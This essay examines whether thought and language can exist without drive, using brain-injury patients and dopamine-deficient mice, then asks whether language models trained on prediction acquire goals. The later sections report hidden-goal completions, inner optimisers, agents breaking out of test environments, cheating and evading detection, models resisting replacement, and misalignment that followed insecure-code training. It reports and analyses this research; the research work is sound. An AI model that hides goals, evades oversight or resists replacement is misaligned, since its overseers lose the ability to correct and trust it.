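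*Deep brain stimulation of the central thalamus restores arousal and motivation* (Arnts, Tewarie and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen after choking on a piece of meat at 29. Eight years later, he watched particular people cross the room, but he did not speak and obeyed commands only occasionally. Within 20 minutes of taking zolpidem, normally a sleeping pill, he would start talking, feed himself and sometimes walk with support, and he was cheerful and curious about the people around him. After about two hours, he returned to his previous state. Electrical stimulation of the thalamus, deep in the brain, later had similar temporary effects.

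This man evidently kept his language for years without using it. But his language may not have been operating during that time, and he had lost more than his drive. He had needed loud sounds and touch to keep him awake, so the drug may have helped him mainly by making him more alert. The professor is better evidence, because he understood and answered questions while his drive was still missing.

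Patients' reports of empty minds suggest that drive matters for thinking. A woman who had recovered from akinetic mutism explained her silence by saying that "nothing ever came to mind". Arnts and colleagues take this to suggest that she had not been thinking at all, though she might have meant only that she had nothing she wished to say. Taken literally, these reports imply that losing drive stops most spontaneous thought, while perception continues and a question is enough to restart thinking. That would roughly fit Fodor's view that we perceive things whether or not we want to. It would also mean that human reasoning needs something to start it, though another person can provide this.

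### Bringing drive back

In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) studied KD, a 41-year-old man who had been outgoing until strokes damaged the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. He then lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving house he "couldn't be bothered" to set up his music system. His IQ was normal and he wasn't depressed.

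In one test, KD watched a traffic light on a screen and had to move his eyes to a target when it turned green. The payment in pence was

R = 150 × e^(−t/100)

where t is the delay in milliseconds after the green light. A delay of 50 milliseconds earned 91 pence, and one of 250 earned 12. Moving before the green light cost 10 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to launch an eye movement, so anyone who wanted the large payments had to commit themselves while the light was still amber and risk the fine. Healthy volunteers made 42 percent of their movements early in this sense, compared with 8 percent for KD.

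KD began to take the risk an hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into the chemical messenger dopamine. He moved early in 14 percent of the first hundred trials and 43 percent of the last hundred. The same dose had no significant effect on healthy volunteers' speed or winnings.

Another test paid people for looking quickly to one side of the screen but not the other. Volunteers were 13 milliseconds faster toward the paid side. Before treatment, KD was equally fast toward both sides. On levodopa, he became 27 milliseconds faster toward the paid side. This difference largely disappeared when he stopped taking the drug, so he hadn't just improved with practice. On another drug, ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, he talked more spontaneously, took an interest in what was happening around him and found a job.

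Before any treatment, KD could follow the instructions, see the target and move his eyes at a normal speed, but he showed no sign that money affected how he did the task. He is only one patient, and dopamine drugs don't always help. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker who lost his drive after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. Levodopa didn't help him, but much of his drive returned over three years. He chose films to watch, went shopping and said that he had started dreaming again.

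Lack of drive can't have been the whole reason for LD's difficulties with producing words, planning and switching between rules. After 15 months, when he still had little initiative, he scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns on which the average is 100. But he could produce only 3 words beginning with a given letter, while healthy people average 16. The word test might need more drive because it doesn't supply a pattern to complete. By 36 months, however, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 percent, yet he still produced only 9 words and remained poor at planning and at switching between rules.

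Riveros and colleagues also cite two earlier patients whose cases come close to a double dissociation. One had damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus and lost drive but not the ability to plan and control thinking. The other had damage to the upper part and showed the opposite pattern. LD's damage was more widespread, so his recovery is weaker evidence about what each circuit does.

### Whether answering a question takes motivation

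Answering a question seems to require at least a little willingness. If so, the professor's case shows that a mind can work with little motivation, but not that it can work without any.

*Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment that bears on this objection. Thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit and thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which also depletes dopamine, squeezed a hand grip. In one task, they squeezed as hard as they were told to. In the other, they could win various sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured the electrical conductance of the patients' skin, which rises when emotion makes people sweat.

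Patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their grip to instructions as well as Parkinson's patients did, and their skin reacted to money in the same way. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake. By Kenton and colleagues' test, their squeezing was not aimed at the money, because changing what a squeeze would earn didn't change how hard they squeezed. It may still have been aimed at something else, such as pleasing the experimenter. To rule that out, researchers would have to vary how much the experimenter seemed to care.

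The skin response suggests that the patients still found money attractive, although the comparison group is not ideal for showing that their reaction was normal, since people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic too. If wanting something means being disposed to go and get it, these patients hardly wanted the money. But if it means that the thing appears good to you, as Stampe and Oddie hold, they may have wanted the money and done nothing about it. They would then be more like Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have desires but no disposition to act, than like people without desires.

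Other cases suggest that preferences can outlast drive. *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man whose personality came back for short periods, several times after a seizure. During one of these periods he asked about the sale of his beloved fishing boat, but he was mute again after a night's sleep. The man who took zolpidem resisted having his teeth brushed even when he did almost nothing else. The professor told Habib that he did things "just because I ought to", which sounds like a motive, though one without pleasure.

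Some prompted answers may be close to reflexes. Arnts and colleagues suggest that the telephone effect occurs when the brain is on a kind of automatic pilot. But Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails. This suggests that prompting has to overcome something, and that understanding a request isn't always enough to produce a response.

The patients make it unlikely that competence declines in proportion to motivation. If it did, the professor, who had lost nearly all his drive, should have understood very little, but he understood sentences perfectly well. None of the patients lacked motivation entirely, so a small amount may still be necessary. Patients can't rule this out, because anyone without even that amount would presumably not respond to a test.

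### Mice without dopamine

Animal experiments can remove dopamine more completely. The geneticist Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that cannot make it. These mice starve to death beside tasty food unless they get regular injections of levodopa, which lets them move and eat for a few hours. Caffeine also gets them moving and eating but doesn't supply dopamine, so researchers can use it to test what an active mouse does without any.

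Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, put such mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On caffeine, the mice chose an arm at random. When they chose correctly, they were slow to approach the food, but they ate all of it. When the researchers later gave them levodopa, the mice preferred the arm with the food on the first day, so they must have learned where it was while they had no dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine is needed for wanting a reward but not for liking it or learning about it.

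Tolman's rats also learned a maze before they had a reason to use what they knew, but they were free to look for food at any time. The mice on caffeine had food in front of them and knew where it was, yet they didn't use this knowledge to make choices. In Anscombe's example, their knowledge was like the detective's record, and they needed dopamine to use it as a shopping list.

A harder task had a different result. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave mice a choice of two levers, only one of which delivered food. Over 12 days, five mice on levodopa learned to prefer that lever, but five on caffeine did not. When the caffeine group switched to levodopa, they had to learn the task gradually, so this time they had not already known which lever to press. But they improved faster than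 the first group had, so they may have learned something while on caffeine.

The researchers suggest that the mice on caffeine may have failed to learn because they reached the food too late to connect it with the lever. Mice on levodopa pressed the lever and went straight to the food, usually within five seconds, while mice on caffeine pressed it, wandered round the chamber a few times and came across the food later. If the researchers are right, drive helped the mice learn by bringing an action and its result close together in time. A learner that received both together, like a robot model trained on recordings, wouldn't need drive for that purpose. But the caffeine itself may also have interfered with learning, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

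The mice in the maze still ate the food they found and, in the researchers' interpretation, still liked it. They had also received levodopa throughout their lives, without which they would have died. The maze experiment separates learning about a reward from pursuing it, but it doesn't show that a mouse could learn if nothing had ever mattered to it.

### Losing language

People with global aphasia lose most of their ability to produce and understand language, typically after a large stroke on the left side of the brain. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* tested two people who lacked most of their left-hemisphere language network, the set of brain areas that responds to spoken and written language. Both could still judge whether an event in a picture was plausible. This requires understanding who is doing what to whom, since a dog biting a postman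 is much more likely than the reverse.

The same work included brain scans of healthy people. Their language areas became active when they judged pictures of events, though less than when they judged sentences. Despite this activity, the two patients show that people don't need these areas to understand the pictures, at least once they have grown up with language. Other parts of the patients' brains may have taken over some of the work since the damage.

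Reasoning about other people also seems to be partly separate from grammar. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports a double dissociation between working out what others think and using sentences that contain one clause inside another, such as "she thinks that he left". People with Broca's aphasia had trouble with such sentences but could infer what others were thinking, and they expressed these inferences in simple clauses. People with moderate Alzheimer's disease could still use such sentences but inferred others' thoughts poorly. Broca's aphasia is much milder than global aphasia, so this result separates thought only from complex grammar, which is one part of language.

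Some researchers doubt that the separation goes much further. In the early twentieth century, the neurologist Henry Head thought that aphasia damaged the purposeful use of symbols in general. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes his claim that patients could do tasks that needed only simple perception but failed when they needed a symbol as an intermediate step, even a non-verbal one.

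*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* gives modern evidence for a similar view. On the Wisconsin test, 70 percent of the patients found at least two of the six sorting rules, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who have great trouble understanding words, found one rule at most. On a test of arranging pictures to tell a story, nine of the ten best performers had no aphasia, although one person with Wernicke's aphasia got 70 percent right. Many patients who had lost mainly grammar did well on both tests, and the researchers accept that grammar is independent of reasoning but doubt that word meanings are.

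These results are a good reason not to claim that thought survives the loss of language unharmed. But the language loss may not have caused the poor reasoning, because a stroke large enough to destroy comprehension may also damage neighbouring areas. The Wisconsin test is also a poor measure of what language contributes, because someone with intact language can fail it badly, as the professor did.

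None of these studies of aphasia measured motivation. Cooperating with the tests doesn't show that a patient's drive was normal, since KD cooperated with his. People who know what they want to say but can't control the muscles to say it provide better evidence that the wish to communicate can survive without speech, although they have lost speech rather than language. According to Arnts and colleagues, these people often manage to communicate through gestures and facial expressions, which helps doctors distinguish them from people with akinetic mutism.

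To show a double dissociation between language and drive, researchers would therefore need to give the same tests of both to patients with global aphasia and patients with auto-activation deficit. Even if they found one, the aphasic patients would mainly show that wanting doesn't require language. Evidence on whether language requires wanting would have to come from the patients who lost their drive. The aphasic patients could also test Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin's claim that people take up distant aims, such as saving for a house, by talking about them. Researchers would have to find out whether someone with global aphasia can form a new aim of this kind, and not just continue with one from before the stroke.

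## Whether a system trained only to predict acquires goals

A base language model starts with no goals, unlike the patients, who had goals before brain damage took away their drive. Its training only adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. It might still acquire goals by reproducing those of the people whose writing it predicts, or by developing an internal planning process with an aim of its own. If its predictions affect the world, training might also favour self-fulfilling ones.

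### Goals borrowed from the text

To predict a story, a language model has to track what the characters want, but like Anscombe's detective, it needn't share their goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished story, David has secretly been seeking the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

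Imitating people can also make a model behave like an agent. Developers once made simple chatbots by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question in a base model's prompt. If software carries out any commands in the assistant's lines, the model takes actions by predicting what the assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate "personas". They argue that post-training, the training developers do after the prediction stage, mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. They say the general idea isn't new, and cite Jacob Andreas (2022) and Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) among those who discussed it earlier.

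One of their examples suggests that a model can easily supply a goal for a character. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and then reasoned about how to keep this hidden. An AI that turns the world into paperclips appears often in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would encourage that goal. The model most likely took it from its training text. But the researchers' sentence already mentioned a secret goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had one beforehand.

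### Whether the goal belongs to the model or the character

Suppose a model playing a travel agent books a flight. On what Marks and colleagues call the operating-system view, the model is like a computer running a simulation, and only the simulated travel agent has the goal of booking the flight. The opposite view compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. It holds that the model is an alien agent that plays the character for its own reasons and might one day stop doing so.

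They also describe a possibility in between. If developers train a model to keep users talking, it might learn a simple rule for switching to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even if none of the characters did. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system would have a goal if it changed its choice of character when users' tastes changed.

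The user gets the same ticket on any of these views, but the difference matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a goal that belongs to a character should disappear when the character does. Consistent with this, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and produced more of the file instead of a poem. Marks and colleagues report that in typical cases like this, models show no more sign of consistent goals than base models do.

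In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two models. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and scored each task based on how often the model chose it. They then trained a simple formula to predict these scores from the model's internal activity. For one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the scores of tasks that were not used to train the formula.

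The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character. The formula had rated harmful tasks 4.5 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics under the ordinary Assistant, but it rated them 1.2 points higher under the evil character. The researchers could also change the chance that Gemma chose one task over another from about 1 percent to about 99 percent by adding the pattern of activity to the model's processing of the first task and subtracting it from the second.

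Gemma seems to use some of the same internal activity to represent different characters' preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a further set of preferences that stayed the same across characters, which is some evidence against the shoggoth view. The evidence from the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, is weaker. Altering this activity in Qwen did not control choices in the same way, and a formula trained on the ordinary Assistant failed to predict the preferences of a version that further training had made sadistic. Larger models may represent different characters' preferences more separately.

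### Planning a sentence and wanting an outcome

A predictor might also need to plan. Suppose it is continuing a poem in rhyming couplets, and the last line ended in "night". It would do better to settle on "light" before starting the next line, and choose the earlier words to lead up to it. This is a kind of planning, and it could even count as goal-directed in a narrow sense, since the model selects words for the rhyme they make possible. But the aim concerns only the text, and the model needn't prefer that anyone read the poem or that the world contain more poetry.

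Chess illustrates the difference better, because a game has an outcome that someone could want. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a model may have to look several moves ahead. But if White has been blundering all game, the best prediction is probably another blunder. A model with the goal of making White win would keep predicting good moves for White, and would be penalised more whenever White made a bad one. Training on real games therefore favours models that can plan for either side over models whose predictions are biased toward one.

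### A planner inside the predictor

Developers choose the penalty that training reduces, but not the procedure that the model learns for reducing it. Some researchers worry that this procedure could be an inner optimiser, a process inside the model that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like sugar and use contraception.

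An inner optimiser might predict text accurately only to prevent training from changing it. Its training penalty could then be as low as that of a model that simply predicts, so developers could not use the penalty to tell them apart. Marks and colleagues mention the view that a base model is already an agent using its predictions for its own ends, but they set it aside as especially extreme.

Training can create agents from scratch. Networks that started from random numbers learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. But those networks were rewarded for winning, so aiming to win was useful. A model trained to predict a fixed body of text gains nothing from having an aim in the world. If the aim ever makes its predictions worse, training works against it, as with the model that aimed for White to win.

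This makes inner optimisers less likely in pure predictors but doesn't rule them out, because training can't correct an aim that never affects a prediction. Such an aim would have to survive millions of adjustments without being useful, or arise as a side effect of a useful ability. The obvious candidate is the ability to simulate agents, which a good predictor of human text needs anyway.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

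A predictor could also acquire goals from the way developers score it. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so completely that its forecast determines a bank's chance of failure. If it forecasts a 5 percent chance, they stay calm and the chance really is 5 percent. If it forecasts 95 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 95 percent. A forecast of 50 percent makes half of them nervous and is also accurate. Researchers call this performative prediction because making the forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

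All three announcements are accurate in the sense that banks fail exactly as often as the forecaster says. They don't score equally well, however. With the logarithmic penalty used in language-model training, the average for announcing 5 percent is

−(0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95) = 0.20

The same calculation gives 0.20 for 95 percent and 0.69 for 50 percent. The scores differ if the forecaster is tested on old records, which its announcements can't affect. The last column below assumes half the banks in those records failed.

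| Announced chance of failure | Average penalty if the forecast makes itself true | Average penalty on the old records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 1.52 |

If a company tries out many forecasters on live banks and keeps those with the lowest penalties, it will end up with forecasters that push banks toward certain survival or certain ruin, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. A forecaster scores equally well whether the bank is saved or destroyed. Nobody has to intend this, and at first the forecasters needn't represent their own influence, since a habit of announcing extreme figures is enough. As with the thermostat, the goal-directed system would then be the forecaster together with the process that selected it. A forecaster that learned to identify the most self-fulfilling announcement would itself be pursuing the goal.

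On the old records, the extreme figures incur more than twice the penalty of the honest 50 percent, so training on those records doesn't reward steering. Most of a base model's training text is a record of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues expected models' earlier outputs to end up in later training text, which would make the record less independent of the model. But the text is still fixed by the time the model has to predict it, so a single round of training doesn't reward the model for having changed it. The danger of rewarding steering is greater if developers repeatedly choose between models by how well their forecasts turned out. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the effects of a model's predictions from becoming a training signal.

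Reinforcement learning from human ratings has a similar problem even when the model makes no forecasts. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, this training explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences. Combined with the imitation of human drives, this creates pressure toward outputs that implicitly steer the world. An answer can earn a high score by being right, but also by changing the rater's opinion, which is a small part of the world.

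### Measuring how hard a model tries

Several research groups have tried to measure goals in models directly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses this formula for how fully a model applies its capabilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full effort − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the model's measuring ability, tested separately, should allow it to reach 18. If its towers average 17, its GD is 2/3. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

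In tests in the spring of 2025, the eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Newer models are far more capable at long tasks, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also covers only goals that the researchers put in the prompt, so a high score doesn't show that a model had any goal before the prompt supplied one. A model that scored low might have been pursuing something else, such as a short answer.

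### Measuring what a model prefers

To find goals that nobody has supplied, researchers let models choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They assumed that a model gives each outcome a value that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is then

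P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ² (the variance) measures how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If a parrot has an average value of 1 and a kayak 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. Some preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences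 if asked directly.

"Utility Engineering" concludes from the consistency of large language models' choices between outcomes that value systems have emerged in them "in a meaningful sense". But a consistent ranking isn't the same as a desire. A website's hotel ratings also rank every pair of hotels without cycles, and the website has no desires. A model that had learned a detailed record of what people value could choose consistently between outcomes without being disposed to bring any of them about.

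*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing dispositions by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a set amount of a task and doing twice as much. They were more likely to choose the smaller amount when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two kinds of task took the same amount of text. The difference was greater in more capable models.

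In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but Wang and colleagues wrote some "leisure" questions to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly all the models strongly preferred the leisure questions. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

These are real regularities in behaviour, but prediction might explain some of them. The researchers based the leisure questions on what models write most readily, so the models may have been choosing whichever option led to the text they were most likely to produce. The finding that more capable models have more consistent preferences also depends partly on weak models that tended to choose an option because of its position. Without the models that did this most, the trend weakened for the questions and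 was no longer statistically significant for a set of professional tasks.

A preference that counts as a goal should also affect how hard a model works. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman that used models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. Similarly, the patients with auto-activation deficit had a skin response to money but didn't squeeze harder to win it. Models also differ from people in how they set their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people gradually explored and learned to achieve a variety of goals, while most of the five models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly.

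### Comparing base models with trained ones

These studies mostly tested finished chatbots, so they can't show whether a model learned something from prediction or from later training. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with base models as a limitation of their work.

Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They gave Claude an unfinished user message saying that a coin toss would decide Claude's next task, either a simple probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, with other tasks and with heads and tails swapped, Claude gave a much higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task. The base model typically gave each result about 50 percent.

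The base model therefore treated the coin as an ordinary coin, while the trained model made a worse prediction that suited its preferences, like the forager who overestimates the chance of berries because she wants them. But Claude may instead have been avoiding a word that would lead to harmful text, since post-training makes models very reluctant to produce certain kinds of it in any setting. That would be closer to a reflex than to a wish about how the coin landed. On either reading, the base model showed no sign of the preference, which suggests that it came from post-training.

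Base models do have some value biases, though. A *reward model*, the separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, starts out as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words to do with "agency", which here means achievement and self-assertion, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words to do with "communion", or warmth toward others. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models.

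Training a model only to predict can leave it with leanings that affect the results of later training. A leaning in word probabilities is not a goal, since a model trained on more sports reports would also give "win" a higher probability without wanting anyone to win. But if developers use such a model to score answers, its leanings influence which behaviour the next model learns, and they then function much more like preferences.

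### Bengio's diagnosis and its rivals

In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, cheated on tasks and tried to avoid detection. According to Bengio, the prediction stage teaches models to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and the patterns they learn carry those goals. Reinforcement learning then makes the models goal-seeking, he says, because it trains them to select actions for their effects. After training ends, they still behave as if rewards were coming. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand, as when we say a plant seeks sunlight, without implying anything about consciousness.

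On this account, some misbehaviour has two sources. For example, a model may resist being replaced because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and also because self-preservation is a common theme in human writing. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from such an incident alone which source was responsible.

The persona account, which Marks and colleagues had published seven months earlier, gives more weight to imitation. Its best evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code. These models also began to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the training rewarded that. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. This difference is hard to explain by reward alone, because the training favoured the same outputs in both cases. Imitation can explain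 it, because only a malicious or careless character would write such code without being asked. Bengio could accept this, since imitation is half of his own explanation.

Wang and colleagues object to explanations based on reward for a different reason, which is that models avoid tedious work even though developers often reward them for doing it. A general habit of saving effort wouldn't explain this, because the models avoided creative tasks of the same length less. But the researchers had no access to the companies' training procedures, which might still explain the avoidance.

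Marks and colleagues accept that their account may become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. They cite conflicting evidence on how much post-training adds. In one study, models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their original training text, which suggests that post-training mainly draws out abilities the models already have. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but the incidents that Bengio describes came later.

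To predict what an agent will do, Bengio advises asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, whereas Marks and colleagues would ask what sort of character would behave as the model did in training. An experiment could compare these approaches by telling an agent that a newer model is about to replace it and will do its current task better. An agent that cared only about completing the task should hand over its notes, but one that was playing an AI from a film might resist anyway.

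## Whether the highest competence requires training toward goals

If training on prediction alone leaves a model with few goals or none, it might also leave the model less capable than it could be. After training a model on prediction, companies use reinforcement learning, largely because it makes models much better at mathematics and programming. Perception and language might therefore be separable from goals only up to a certain level of skill.

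### The pebble collector

The boldest case that competence depends on goals is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by a group at the AI company DeepMind that included Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence serves to maximise some reward. In one example, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. It would not need separate rewards for seeing or talking.

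"Reward is enough" also argues that reward would produce better perception than training on labelled pictures. For example, mistaking a crocodile for a log matters much more to an animal that is swimming than to one on the bank, and turning one's head to check for predators takes time and energy. An agent that learns from reward takes into account both the harm a mistake would do and the effort of looking. The paper accepts that predicting text has brought great progress in language, but questions whether it is enough. A salesperson learns which words sell, and people facing a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains.

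Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. But Go has simple, fixed rules, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need in a world like ours.

Even if reward is enough to produce perception and language, it may not be necessary. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might learn to see, but image classifiers have already learned to recognise objects without any such goal. Silver and colleagues come closer to claiming necessity when they say that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions, and so can't by itself be enough for "goal-oriented intelligence". That is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether a predictor could see or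 understand. They also expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities, so an ability such as eyesight presumably doesn't contain the particular goal it was learned for.

Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that Silver and colleagues' thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and that its defenders mostly repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Silver and colleagues concede that, for any behaviour, one can choose a reward that it maximises. They say their claim is stronger because it predicts that abilities will arise as by-products of pursuing some other goal. That version is testable, but nobody has yet produced an agent that learned to talk by pursuing a simple goal such as collecting pebbles.

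In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to reducing reward to a single number. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of several aims. This dispute is about what form reward should take, so it doesn't support the view that intelligence is possible without reward.

### Sutton on predicting text

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes a shift from AI that learns only from human data to AI that learns from its own interactions and observations, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a goal because it "doesn't change the world".

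Sutton uses John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a system without goals can't be intelligent, however much knowledge it contains. Sutton and LawZero agree that a pure predictor has no goals, but Sutton considers this a fatal defect and LawZero sees it as the main advantage.

Sutton also argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen. This is too strong, because people often write down what happened. To predict the next line of a laboratory notebook, for example, a model has to predict the result of the experiment. Sutton further objects that a model won't learn anything if a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Patel replied that a model can change its approach halfway through a maths problem, but Sutton means lasting changes to its weights, which normally stay fixed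 after release. Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that most of the computing power used on a language model goes into running it after release, so a model that doesn't learn during use misses a great deal of experience.

That is a good argument for letting models keep learning, but it doesn't show that they need goals. A weather program could correct itself every evening by comparing its forecast with the day's rainfall, without preferring one kind of weather to another.

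Sutton spoke more favourably of language models in 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls them an amazing breakthrough in the skilful use of language, which he considers about 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. He also thinks they have no goals, so he evidently accepts that a system can use language skilfully without any. He thinks they lack the ability to learn how the world works from experience and then plan with that knowledge. Javed, his business partner, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. People would have to solve the problem themselves before they could generate training data for the drone, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need them to solve it first.

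### Two hundred and fifty-six attempts

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually gives a model one point if its final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new ways of reasoning or makes it use the ones it already has more reliably. To find out, they let the model try each problem many times and count how many problems it solves at least once. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

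1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 60 percent on one but lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 percent of the problems on average, compared with 2 percent for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 99.4 percent chance of solving each problem at least once, so it almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

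*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

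Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Guessing matters even less in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. It examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Brief training mostly improved how the model formatted its answers, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

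Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, makes this claim for prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems that its base model can't.

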